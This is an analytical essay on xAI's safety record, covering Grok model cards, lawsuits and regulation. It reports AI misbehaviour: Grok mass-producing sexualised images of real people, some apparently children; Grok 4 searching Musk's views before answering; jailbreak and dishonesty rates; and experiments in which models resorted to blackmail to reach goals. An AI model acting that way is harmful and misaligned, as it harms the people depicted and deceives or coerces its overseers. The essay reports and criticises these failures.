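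Later cards seem to have come out after their models. SpaceXAI, as xAI was by then also called, launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), but dated the card 14 July and revised it on 20 July. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that Grok 4.6, released in August, was the second model in a row to ship without a card. SpaceXAI has since published that card too. SB 53 requires the report on risk assessments at release, so even a delay of a few days could matter legally.

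SpaceXAI said the main purpose of its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) was to detail what the model can do, and most of the card is about coding, engineering and office work. The model scored 65.5 percent on the virology test, about three times the expert average from the February 2025 draft. SpaceXAI called the model's knowledge of biology and chemistry "sub-threshold" but did not say where the threshold was.

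Grok 4.5's safeguards, however, performed well in SpaceXAI's own tests. With all of them switched on, the model failed to refuse 2.1 percent of dangerous requests about biology and 3.3 percent of those about chemistry. Both rates would have met the old 1-in-20 limit if the test questions were comparable. When testers used known tricks to get around the safeguards, the model complied with 0.73 percent of requests it should have refused.

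The dishonesty rate was 0.67 percent on another new version of MASK, which no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. The change was sensible, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant may not be deceiving anyone, but it means nobody can compare the score with earlier ones. SpaceXAI now treats the result as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", so even a bad score would not by itself hold back a model.

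The Grok 4.5 card omits the automated audit from April and reports no test of manipulation, which the framework had named as one of the four main risks two weeks earlier. The card does report how well Grok can do parts of SpaceXAI's own AI research, and lists this ability among the model's strengths. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test for it as a possible danger, according to AI Lab Watch, because AI systems that speed up AI research could make progress harder to control. The behaviour section of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* covers only MASK and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong.

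By then xAI could no longer argue, as it had for Grok Code Fast 1, that its model was too weak to worry about. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Grok 4.6 matched OpenAI's flagship GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of nine benchmarks and scored one point below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SpaceXAI had used Grok 4.5 to improve part of Grok 4.6's training.

In a post about Grok's use in biology, SpaceXAI wrote that it considers the risk of refusing routine biological work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Refusals can do harm, for example by slowing down people trying to detect an outbreak. But a scientist whose request Grok refuses can usually use another tool, while the victims of a biological weapon have no such remedy. This is an odd position for Musk's company, given his warnings.

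### Outside ratings and Kim's complaint

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade developers in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and xAI a D. No company got higher than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses humans.

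SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how developers manage risk, using standards from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. xAI came close to Google DeepMind even though it had only its draft framework at the time. That may be because SaferAI's method gives a lot of weight to what companies write down, while the Future of Life Institute's panel also considers what they do. Both ratings predate the framework xAI wrote for SB 53 and its 2026 system cards.

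In a June 2026 complaint, Devin Kim alleges that one of xAI's co-founders ignored safety directives from Musk. The allegation is untested. If it is true, Musk's concern about safety went beyond his public statements, but he failed to make xAI act on it. As chief executive, he could have held back a release until his staff had done what he asked.

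## What went wrong with Grok in public?

Grok failed in public four times in 2025. In May it answered unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, and in July it praised Hitler. Changes to its instructions caused both failures. A new version released in July searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. From late December Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, some of them apparently children, through an editing tool that xAI had released without a block on undressing people in photographs. These images have led to most of the official action.

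### Changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, people who tagged Grok on X with questions about baseball and other everyday subjects got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had helped to spread. The next day, xAI said someone had changed the system prompt behind Grok's replies on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May, instructing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its normal review, but did not name the person responsible.

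Something similar had happened in February, when users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had added it without asking. After the May incident xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's replies around the clock.

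Less than two months later, on 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Nolan reports that xAI apologised for what it called "horrific behavior". The company traced the posts to an update of the software that passes instructions to the chatbot, not to the underlying language model. The update contained outdated instructions telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which meant it could answer extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI removed the instructions and rewrote that part of the system.

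By xAI's own account, the instructions were live for 16 hours, a long time given that the company had promised round-the-clock monitoring. Because xAI published its prompts, outsiders could see that it had recently told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could support them, a line the company deleted on the day of the posts. The episode did little damage to xAI's business with the US government. Six days after the posts, the Defense Department announced a contract with the company worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

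### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 the day after the "MechaHitler" posts. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and watched it search X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told it to do so. xAI's explanation was that Grok 4 reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, but that it was xAI's model and should therefore find out what the company or Musk had said.

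The new model had a second problem with searches. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found a meme about the previous version's posts and sometimes answered "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt again and published the new wording.

Nobody seems to have told Grok 4 to look up Musk's views, so this was a different kind of failure from the one in May. A tester who asked a few political questions and read the model's searches would probably have noticed the problem before release.

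### Sexualised images of real people

In December 2025, Grok's image generation and editing features became available to all users, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Anyone on X could reply to another person's photo, tag Grok and ask it to change the person's clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. It did not require the consent of the person pictured. Grok typically refused to produce nudes but complied with requests to show people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. After Musk shared an image of himself in a bikini, Grok's output rose to nearly 600,000 images a day, according to The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*.

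Three separate analyses estimated how many sexualised images Grok produced. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over a 24-hour period in early January. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) gave the highest estimate, about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

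The center, a campaign group that has often criticised X, based its estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. An estimate of 23,000 images of children implies roughly 100 in the sample. That is enough to show that the problem was large, but the exact number is uncertain, and age is hard to judge from a picture. "Sexualised" is also a broader category than "illegal", though some images were clearly illegal. In *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and reports such material, said its analysts had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok.

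About a week after the foundation published its finding, Musk denied knowing of "any naked underage images" made by Grok, as Robins-Early (2026) reports in *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*. An apology that circulated at the start of January came from Grok, not the company. Grok had generated it because a user asked for one, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026).

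X first restricted image editing to paying users, then announced on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The New York Times found that the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app or website. In April, NBC News found dozens of new sexual images and videos, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok’s Chatbot for Kids Exposed for Sexually Explicit Content by NCOSE* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that another investigation had a similar result.

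In September 2026 The New York Times and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity that runs Canada's tip line for online child abuse, both found that X still hosted child sexual abuse material. *X continues to host CSAM content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported the Canadian finding that Grok was still generating banned content. But PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, a Hungarian report on the same investigations, said that X had reined Grok in but could not control what its users posted. Both reports could be true if Grok was producing less of this material but had not stopped.

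xAI could have prevented much of this. It took about three weeks to introduce a block on the most common kind of request, so the block was technically feasible, and "nudify" apps had already shown what people would do with such a tool. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

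### Investigations and lawsuits

By early December 2026 no regulator in the European Union or the United Kingdom had announced a fine over the images, and the American lawsuits were still at an early stage. In the clearest official finding, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that X and xAI had broken the law by launching the image tool "without implementing appropriate safeguards at the outset", according to Global News. The commissioner cannot fine companies under that law.

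In the United States, Oregon and Virginia sued on 23 November. The defendants include X, SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, which the lawsuits call SpaceX Super Intelligence. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, lists the safeguards that Oregon says were missing or inadequate:

- testing by people who try to make the tool misbehave before its release
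- filters on requests and on finished images
- evaluations by independent outsiders
- monitoring of the tricks that users find to get round restrictions

Oregon also points to reports of suspected child exploitation that X and xAI sent to the national clearinghouse for such cases, which rose from 116,850 in December to 220,234 in January. The increase fits the state's case, but companies also file more reports when they look harder for exploitation. A more damaging figure, if correct, is that fewer than 13,500 of over 135,000 reports from xAI initially contained enough information for investigators to act on.

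The company replied that people who made this material had deliberately broken its rules and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of the most explicit images, but it can't explain the bikini edits, which Grok produced in response to plain requests and which the company didn't block until January.

According to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026), New Mexico filed its own suit on 1 December and named Musk personally. Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026) reports that the state alleges employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned the defendants, and that it wants $5,000 for each wilful violation. All three states rely on consumer protection law, so they do not need an AI safety statute, but they must show that the companies misled people or acted unfairly.

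Victims have also sued xAI. The law firm Lieff Cabraser filed a class action for minors in California in March. In a later case, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI trained Grok on abuse images, including Grok's own earlier output, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. xAI has itself challenged a Minnesota law against nudification tools in court and sued a South Carolina man who allegedly used Grok to make abuse material. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI blames the user in the South Carolina case, while plaintiffs in other suits blame xAI.

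The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for unrelated breaches. A separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect at the start of December 2026.

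Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. Three weeks later it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, so the case is about how X protected its users. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it narrowed the case to illegal content in October and had not yet issued even a provisional finding. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* mentions a separate investigation by the UK's data protection regulator.

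### Failures at other developers

xAI's competitors have had embarrassing failures of their own. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it depicted Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed harmful decisions, such as giving up medication. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good. That August, Reuters revealed internal Meta guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them.

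Wired reported in December 2025 that users had also got Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis. Unlike those chatbots, Grok posted the results under the woman's own photo on a social network, where abuse would spread faster. xAI also marketed a "spicy" mode for sexual content, and it stands out for repeating a failure soon after promising to prevent it, as it did between May and July 2025.

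### The link to catastrophic risk

Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 would have covered any of these failures, because both concern harm on the scale of mass casualties. Critics of xAI nevertheless treated the failures as a warning about that kind of harm, arguing that a company that doesn't notice its chatbot praising Hitler may also miss that the chatbot can help someone make a weapon. After discussing the "MechaHitler" posts, Boaz Barak of OpenAI turned directly to the missing dangerous-capability evaluations and said it was "unclear if any safety training was done", according to Al-Sibai.

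The two problems should be kept apart, partly because offensive output requires no dangerous ability. Microsoft's chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016, when no chatbot could have helped anyone build a weapon. Grok 4.5's good results on dangerous biology requests also suggest that a company can tolerate crude jokes and sexual content while strictly filtering questions about pathogens. A well-mannered model can still be unsafe. Nolan mentions experiments by Anthropic in which leading models from several developers frequently resorted to blackmail when the researchers left them few other ways to reach their goals. A developer that concentrated on avoiding embarrassment could miss such behaviour.

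This reply is mostly convincing about the images. xAI wanted a more permissive product than its rivals had, and it left out a restriction it could have added. That was a serious failure to protect people, but it is weak evidence that xAI would lose control of a more capable model. It does show that the company would release a tool with an obvious potential for abuse and add protection after the abuse had begun, which would be too late with a biological weapon.

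The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 is harder to dismiss. If xAI's account is correct, one person changed the behaviour of a system with millions of users without approval, and the company found out only after Grok had posted strange replies about South Africa. xAI's protection against biological misuse also depends on filters and instructions that its staff can change. Someone with similar access might be able to weaken them, and the effect would be much less visible than those replies. xAI promised stricter reviews, but the July posts showed that harmful instructions could still reach the public version of Grok.

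Devin Kim's 2026 lawsuit against xAI involves both kinds of risk. Kim, a former engineer at the company, says xAI fired him after he warned that Grok could encourage discrimination and make it easier to obtain weapons, according to a summary in the OECD's *xAI Faces Lawsuit Over Unsafe AI Practices and Harmful Content Generation*. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, xAI punished an employee for the kind of warning that SB 1047's whistleblower rules would have protected, at least if the warning involved weapons capable of mass casualties and he took it to the state.

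## Has Musk backed AI regulation since 2024?

Only in general terms. In September 2026 Musk endorsed a call for AI companies to slow down, but there is no public record of him backing a particular AI safety bill since SB 1047. xAI has accepted some rules on catastrophic risk, while suing to block three state laws on other subjects. The record is easier to follow with Musk's own words, the company's formal positions and its lawsuits kept apart:

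| Date | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | xAI position | Agrees to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, but not the other two |
| 29 December 2025 | Lawsuit | Sues California over AB 2013, on training data |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI position | Declares that it complies with SB 53 |
| 9 April 2026 | Lawsuit | Sues Colorado over SB 24-205, on discrimination by AI systems |
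| May 2026 | Musk's words | Denies helping to stop Trump's order on model testing |
| 27 July 2026 | Lawsuit | Sues Minnesota over HF 1606, on AI nude images |
| August 2026 | Musk's words | Tells staff that AI will inevitably escape human control |
| September 2026 | Musk's words | Backs a call to slow AI development |

### xAI's formal positions

The Future of Life Institute tracks what developers say about AI law as part of its AI Safety Index. In November 2025 it credited xAI with Musk's 2024 post but found no public stance from the company on three later issues: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act (a similar measure, which the governor signed that December), and preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws or bars states from making them.

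Some of xAI's competitors did more harm to these bills than xAI's silence could have. According to the institute, Meta opposed the RAISE Act through several affiliated groups and called for preemption. TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed SB 53. OpenAI took no position on SB 53, but it supported preemption and urged Newsom to follow federal and global standards instead of adding new requirements. Of the large American developers, only Anthropic endorsed SB 53. But SB 53 required much less of developers than SB 1047, which Musk had supported a year earlier, so he had less reason to hesitate over it.

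On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to share safety test results with the government. Musk was then one of Trump's closest advisers and worked for the administration until the end of May, but he does not seem to have objected in public or asked for a replacement. That summer Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Musk fiercely attacked the budget bill, but for its cost rather than for the moratorium.

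xAI did take a position in Europe. The EU's code of practice for AI developers has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In July 2025 xAI said it would sign only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts of the EU's rules would badly harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and Meta refused to sign any of it. The Future of Life Institute still listed xAI as having no stance on the EU's AI Act in November, but it had carried that entry over from its summer edition.

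The promise was modest, because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the code. Signing gives them an agreed way to show that they comply. Still, xAI chose to accept the chapter on catastrophic risk when it could have refused to sign, as Meta did, and its June 2026 framework uses the code's terminology. xAI similarly declared that it complied with SB 53.

### California's law on training data

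Newsom signed AB 2013 in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians since 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including where the data came from, how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned it. xAI sued three days before the law took effect.

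In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law while the case went on. Its main argument was that California would be taking its property without compensation by forcing it to publish trade secrets, which are valuable only while they stay secret. According to xAI, the sources and size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them are trade secrets that competitors could use to copy Grok.

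xAI also argued that the state was compelling it to speak, and that courts should therefore apply strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass. Finally, it called the law too vague, since AB 2013 doesn't define "dataset" or explain how general a high-level summary may be.

xAI argued that consumers care how well a model performs, not what data went into it, and that it had already given them information about performance. Its example was the system card for Grok 4 Fast, a model that had exceeded the company's own limit on dishonesty in one mode. In a footnote, xAI added that it had published a limited disclosure "as a precaution", leaving out its trade secrets, but the document it cited was its framework for catastrophic risk, possibly by mistake.

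Judge Jesus Bernal turned xAI down on 4 March 2026. He accepted that the company had the right to sue, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but found its trade-secret claim too abstract, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. The speech claim came closer. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his view that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on it, though not a likelihood. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. It had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

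OpenAI and Anthropic have both published summaries of their training data. This makes it harder to argue that developers can't work out what the law requires, although it does not rule out trade secrets in xAI's own data. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, was among those who filed briefs supporting California. It argued that the public needs more transparency about AI systems.

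AB 2013 is mainly a consumer law, but it has some bearing on catastrophic risk. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Without disclosure, outsiders can't tell whether a developer has removed it. The point is reasonable, but a high-level summary would probably be too general to show this. A developer could truthfully write that it had filtered its scientific data without saying whether it had removed papers on dangerous viruses.

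### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205, signed in May 2024, covered AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or approve their mortgage. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", explain publicly how they did so, and tell the state's attorney general about known risks. Each violation could have cost $20,000. xAI said the law applied to Grok because employers can use Grok to screen CVs and mortgage brokers can use it to process documents.

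xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes nearly every step in building a chatbot as an editorial decision, from choosing the training data to writing the system prompt. xAI argued that Colorado was therefore compelling speech, by forcing Grok to adopt the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The law exempted discrimination intended to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and xAI claimed that this favoured one kind of discrimination over another and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also called the law vague and accused Colorado of regulating business in other states.

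Some of xAI's evidence was thin. It cited a blogger's test in which four chatbots were asked whether to walk or drive to a petrol station 100 feet away to fill up a car. Only Grok answered "drive", and xAI suggested that its rivals suffered from "eco-bias". They more likely made a simple reasoning mistake. As proof of Grok's commitment to the truth, xAI quoted an instruction telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims it could support. xAI had deleted a similar line on the day Grok praised Hitler, and had evidently restored it by the time of Grok 4.1.

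But others disliked the law too. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations, and Philip Weiser, the attorney general xAI was suing, had called it "really problematic" the previous summer. Colorado's legislators had already delayed it.

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. This was the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*. Trump had ordered the department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and Colorado's was the only one he named in the order. xAI's lawsuit gave the administration a first case in its campaign against state regulation, though xAI may have had no stated position on preemption.

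The court soon suspended enforcement with both sides' agreement, and on 14 May Colorado replaced the law with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. The new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged. EPIC, a privacy group that defends state regulation, concedes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that this may make some or all of the company's claims moot. xAI's lawsuit may have hastened the change, but Polis had been asking for one since 2024.

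The freeze also applies to the replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules to ask for an injunction, and that the state scheduled a hearing on its draft rules for 26 October. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November.

### Minnesota's law on AI nude images

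Minnesota passed its law, HF 1606, after Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images the previous winter. It bars companies from letting users generate realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part not visible in the original photo. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue. Only one legislator voted against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

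xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. It argued that HF 1606 was "overbroad", meaning that the ban covered speech the state has no right to forbid along with the abuse it was aimed at. This argument has some support outside the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), by a writer with little sympathy for Musk or for nudification apps, agrees that the law was not narrowly tailored. The Justice Department backed xAI here as well, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

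The trial judge twice ruled against xAI without deciding its free speech claim. He refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, which suggested that the harm was not urgent. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he refused a longer-lasting injunction on 4 September for much the same reason and found that the public interest strongly favoured the state.

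xAI appealed the same day. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, suspended the law during the appeal, in a single sentence that gave no reasons. That was xAI's clearest courtroom win of the three cases, but no court has yet explained whether the ban is constitutional.

### Do the lawsuits contradict his support for SB 1047?

Opposing these three laws is consistent with having backed SB 1047, because none of them is mainly about catastrophic risk. A person can want strict tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons without wanting a state to police bias in hiring software. xAI made the same distinction in Europe, where it accepted the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules. It does not appear to have challenged SB 53, the law most similar to SB 1047.

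The Minnesota case fits this defence least well. Musk's 2024 comparison of AI with other regulated products applies easily to a tool that undresses people in photographs, and Grok had already caused this harm by the time Minnesota acted. xAI asked the court to block the law, and there is no sign that it has proposed a narrower one, which weakens any argument that Musk supports such rules in principle and objects only to this one's wording.

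xAI's legal arguments are a bigger problem than its choice of targets, because some of them could also be used against a law like SB 1047. One is the argument against forced disclosure. SB 53 works almost entirely by making developers publish things, as SB 1047 would partly have done. X had already won a ruling of this kind, against a California law on reporting how it moderates posts. The Ninth Circuit issued it on 4 September 2024, nine days after Musk endorsed SB 1047, and xAI relies on it in the AB 2013 case.

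If the court extends that reasoning to AI developers in general, SB 53 will be open to legal challenge. CAIDP warns that a ruling on broad constitutional grounds could discourage other states from requiring disclosure. A win on trade secrets alone would do much less damage, since SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets.

xAI's argument about interstate commerce is also relevant. It told the Colorado court that a state may not directly regulate development that takes place elsewhere. SB 1047 would also have reached developers in other states. The Supreme Court weakened this type of argument in 2023, when it rejected the pork industry's challenge to California's rules on how farmers in other states raise pigs. In the same complaint, xAI quoted Trump's objection to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". OpenAI had made almost the same complaint about SB 1047.

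A company could extend the free-speech argument by claiming that guardrails are editorial choices, so no state may require them. In the Colorado complaint, xAI lists guardrails among a developer's "value judgments", and its examples include filters that stop a model from explaining how to build weapons of mass destruction. xAI did not argue that states can't require guardrails, and a court would find preventing mass casualties a far stronger justification for a law than preventing biased hiring.

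Company lawyers tend to use whatever arguments are available, so the complaints are poor evidence of what Musk thinks about catastrophic risk. But if xAI's broader arguments succeed, the precedent will make it harder for states to pass the kind of law he once asked for, whatever he thinks now. xAI noted in April 2026 that Congress had not enacted a national one.

### Trump's order on model testing

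In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an executive order on powerful AI models, prompted partly by concern about Mythos, a model Anthropic had declined to release publicly. Under the order, developers would have given the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement, so the order was much weaker than SB 1047. Trump called off the signing hours before it was due.

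Several news organisations reported that Musk had helped to stop the executive order. Semafor reported that Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, persuaded the White House to drop it. The Washington Post also attributed the decision to last-minute calls from the three men. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three had spoken with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, but gave the president's own dislike of regulation as the main reason. Politico's account focused on a call from Sacks.

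Musk called the Washington Post's report false. "I still don't know what was in that executive order," he wrote on X, adding that Trump had spoken to him only after deciding not to sign. Meta said the same about Zuckerberg, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*

The evidence against Musk is weaker than the evidence against Sacks. It comes from unnamed people, possibly the same ones in each report, and some of them may have wanted to shift the blame. Musk disputes when he and Trump talked, but not that they did, and the period Axios gives is too long to settle the timing. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, a view he could have reached without Musk.

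The denial is unflattering to Musk even if it is entirely true. He had called for AI oversight since 2014, and Axios had published details of the order earlier that week. His denial would mean that on the day the president was supposed to sign the order, he didn't know about the federal government's main plan for testing the most powerful models.

Trump signed another version in June, asking developers to voluntarily submit models for an evaluation of cybersecurity risks and leaving the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models to evaluate. OpenAI responded that the evaluations should be mandatory and that a civilian body, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should run them, according to Nusca (2026), in *Breaking convention, SpaceX sets IPO price before roadshow*. Musk does not seem to have taken a public position on the June version.

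By mid-2026, OpenAI and Musk had almost swapped positions on AI regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 but now wanted compulsory testing, and Semafor reported that it was also promoting state regulation. Its call for federal rules was consistent with its 2024 letter to Wiener, and it may well have hoped to shape those rules in its own favour, but it had at least made a proposal that others could examine.

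### The call to slow down

Musk was still worried about AI in August 2026, when he spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had bought for $60 billion. He told them that AI would inevitably become impossible for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before anyone else did. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, objected that it hardly matters who builds a system nobody will be able to control.

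Musk could have answered that whoever builds advanced AI first can shape its values while people still have some control. That would make his argument coherent, but nothing like it appears in the reported remarks. With or without this point, the argument is a reason to hurry, and it is hard to reconcile with SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

Less than three weeks later, Musk took the opposite position, backing a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. In an essay published on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei wrote that the industry "must slow the pace" of improving its models. His main fear was that AI systems able to improve themselves would outrun companies' ability to control them. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both backed the call that day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*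 (Murphy, 2026).

A few days before Musk gave his support, an Anthropic employee publicly resigned, accusing the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives". Musk at first dismissed the resignation as a "psy op", or psychological manipulation, but by the weekend he was agreeing with the head of Anthropic.

The endorsement was Musk's clearest public support for restraint since his post on SB 1047, but it did not commit him to anything. Like the pause letter he signed in 2023, it was about what the whole industry should do, and a company can agree to that while waiting for others to act first. A general slowdown would also help a developer slightly behind the leaders, as xAI was.

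Musk's financial interests conflict here. SpaceX sells computing capacity to Anthropic and might lose some of that business in a real slowdown. The same arrangement gives Musk a reason to stay on good terms with Amodei, and makes his support less like that of an independent rival.

There is no public sign that xAI delayed a model, revised its safety framework or supported a bill in the following three months. Its lawyers continued their existing cases, winning the suspension of Minnesota's law in October and arguing against AB 2013 in November. Those cases are about other subjects, so pursuing them did not break any promise. But xAI could have put numerical limits back into its framework without waiting for Anthropic, OpenAI or any government to agree.

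## How have safety groups treated xAI?

Some safety groups have advised xAI and others have campaigned against it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, became an adviser when Musk founded xAI, and the company later used several safety tests that his organisation had helped create. Watchdogs such as The Midas Project publicised xAI's broken promises, and in May 2026 four groups warned investors about the company. Neither approach got xAI to keep to its own safety limits. Safety groups still criticised Musk after he endorsed SB 1047, but they put less organised pressure on xAI than on OpenAI.

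### Dan Hendrycks's role at xAI

Hendrycks began advising Musk on AI safety in 2023, according to *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* (Goldman, 2024). He took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, and kept his job as executive director of the Center for AI Safety. The Center's Action Fund later co-sponsored SB 1047, and Goldman writes that Hendrycks played a big part in drafting it.

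One objection is that Hendrycks advised one AI developer while helping to write the rules for all of them, and might have shaped the bill to suit xAI or slow down its rivals. Hendrycks answered that he had no financial stake in xAI. In November 2024 he also became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. He said Scale AI paid him $12 a year and xAI paid him $1.

The bill supports him, since it gave xAI no advantage over its rivals. But an adviser can have other reasons to avoid criticising a company. Access to Musk is valuable to anyone who campaigns on AI safety, and it may have helped win his endorsement of SB 1047. Hendrycks would have risked losing that access by criticising xAI publicly. During the dispute over Grok 4's missing system card, he defended the company without giving any test results. The head of a safety organisation with no ties to xAI could have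 joined the critics in asking for test results.

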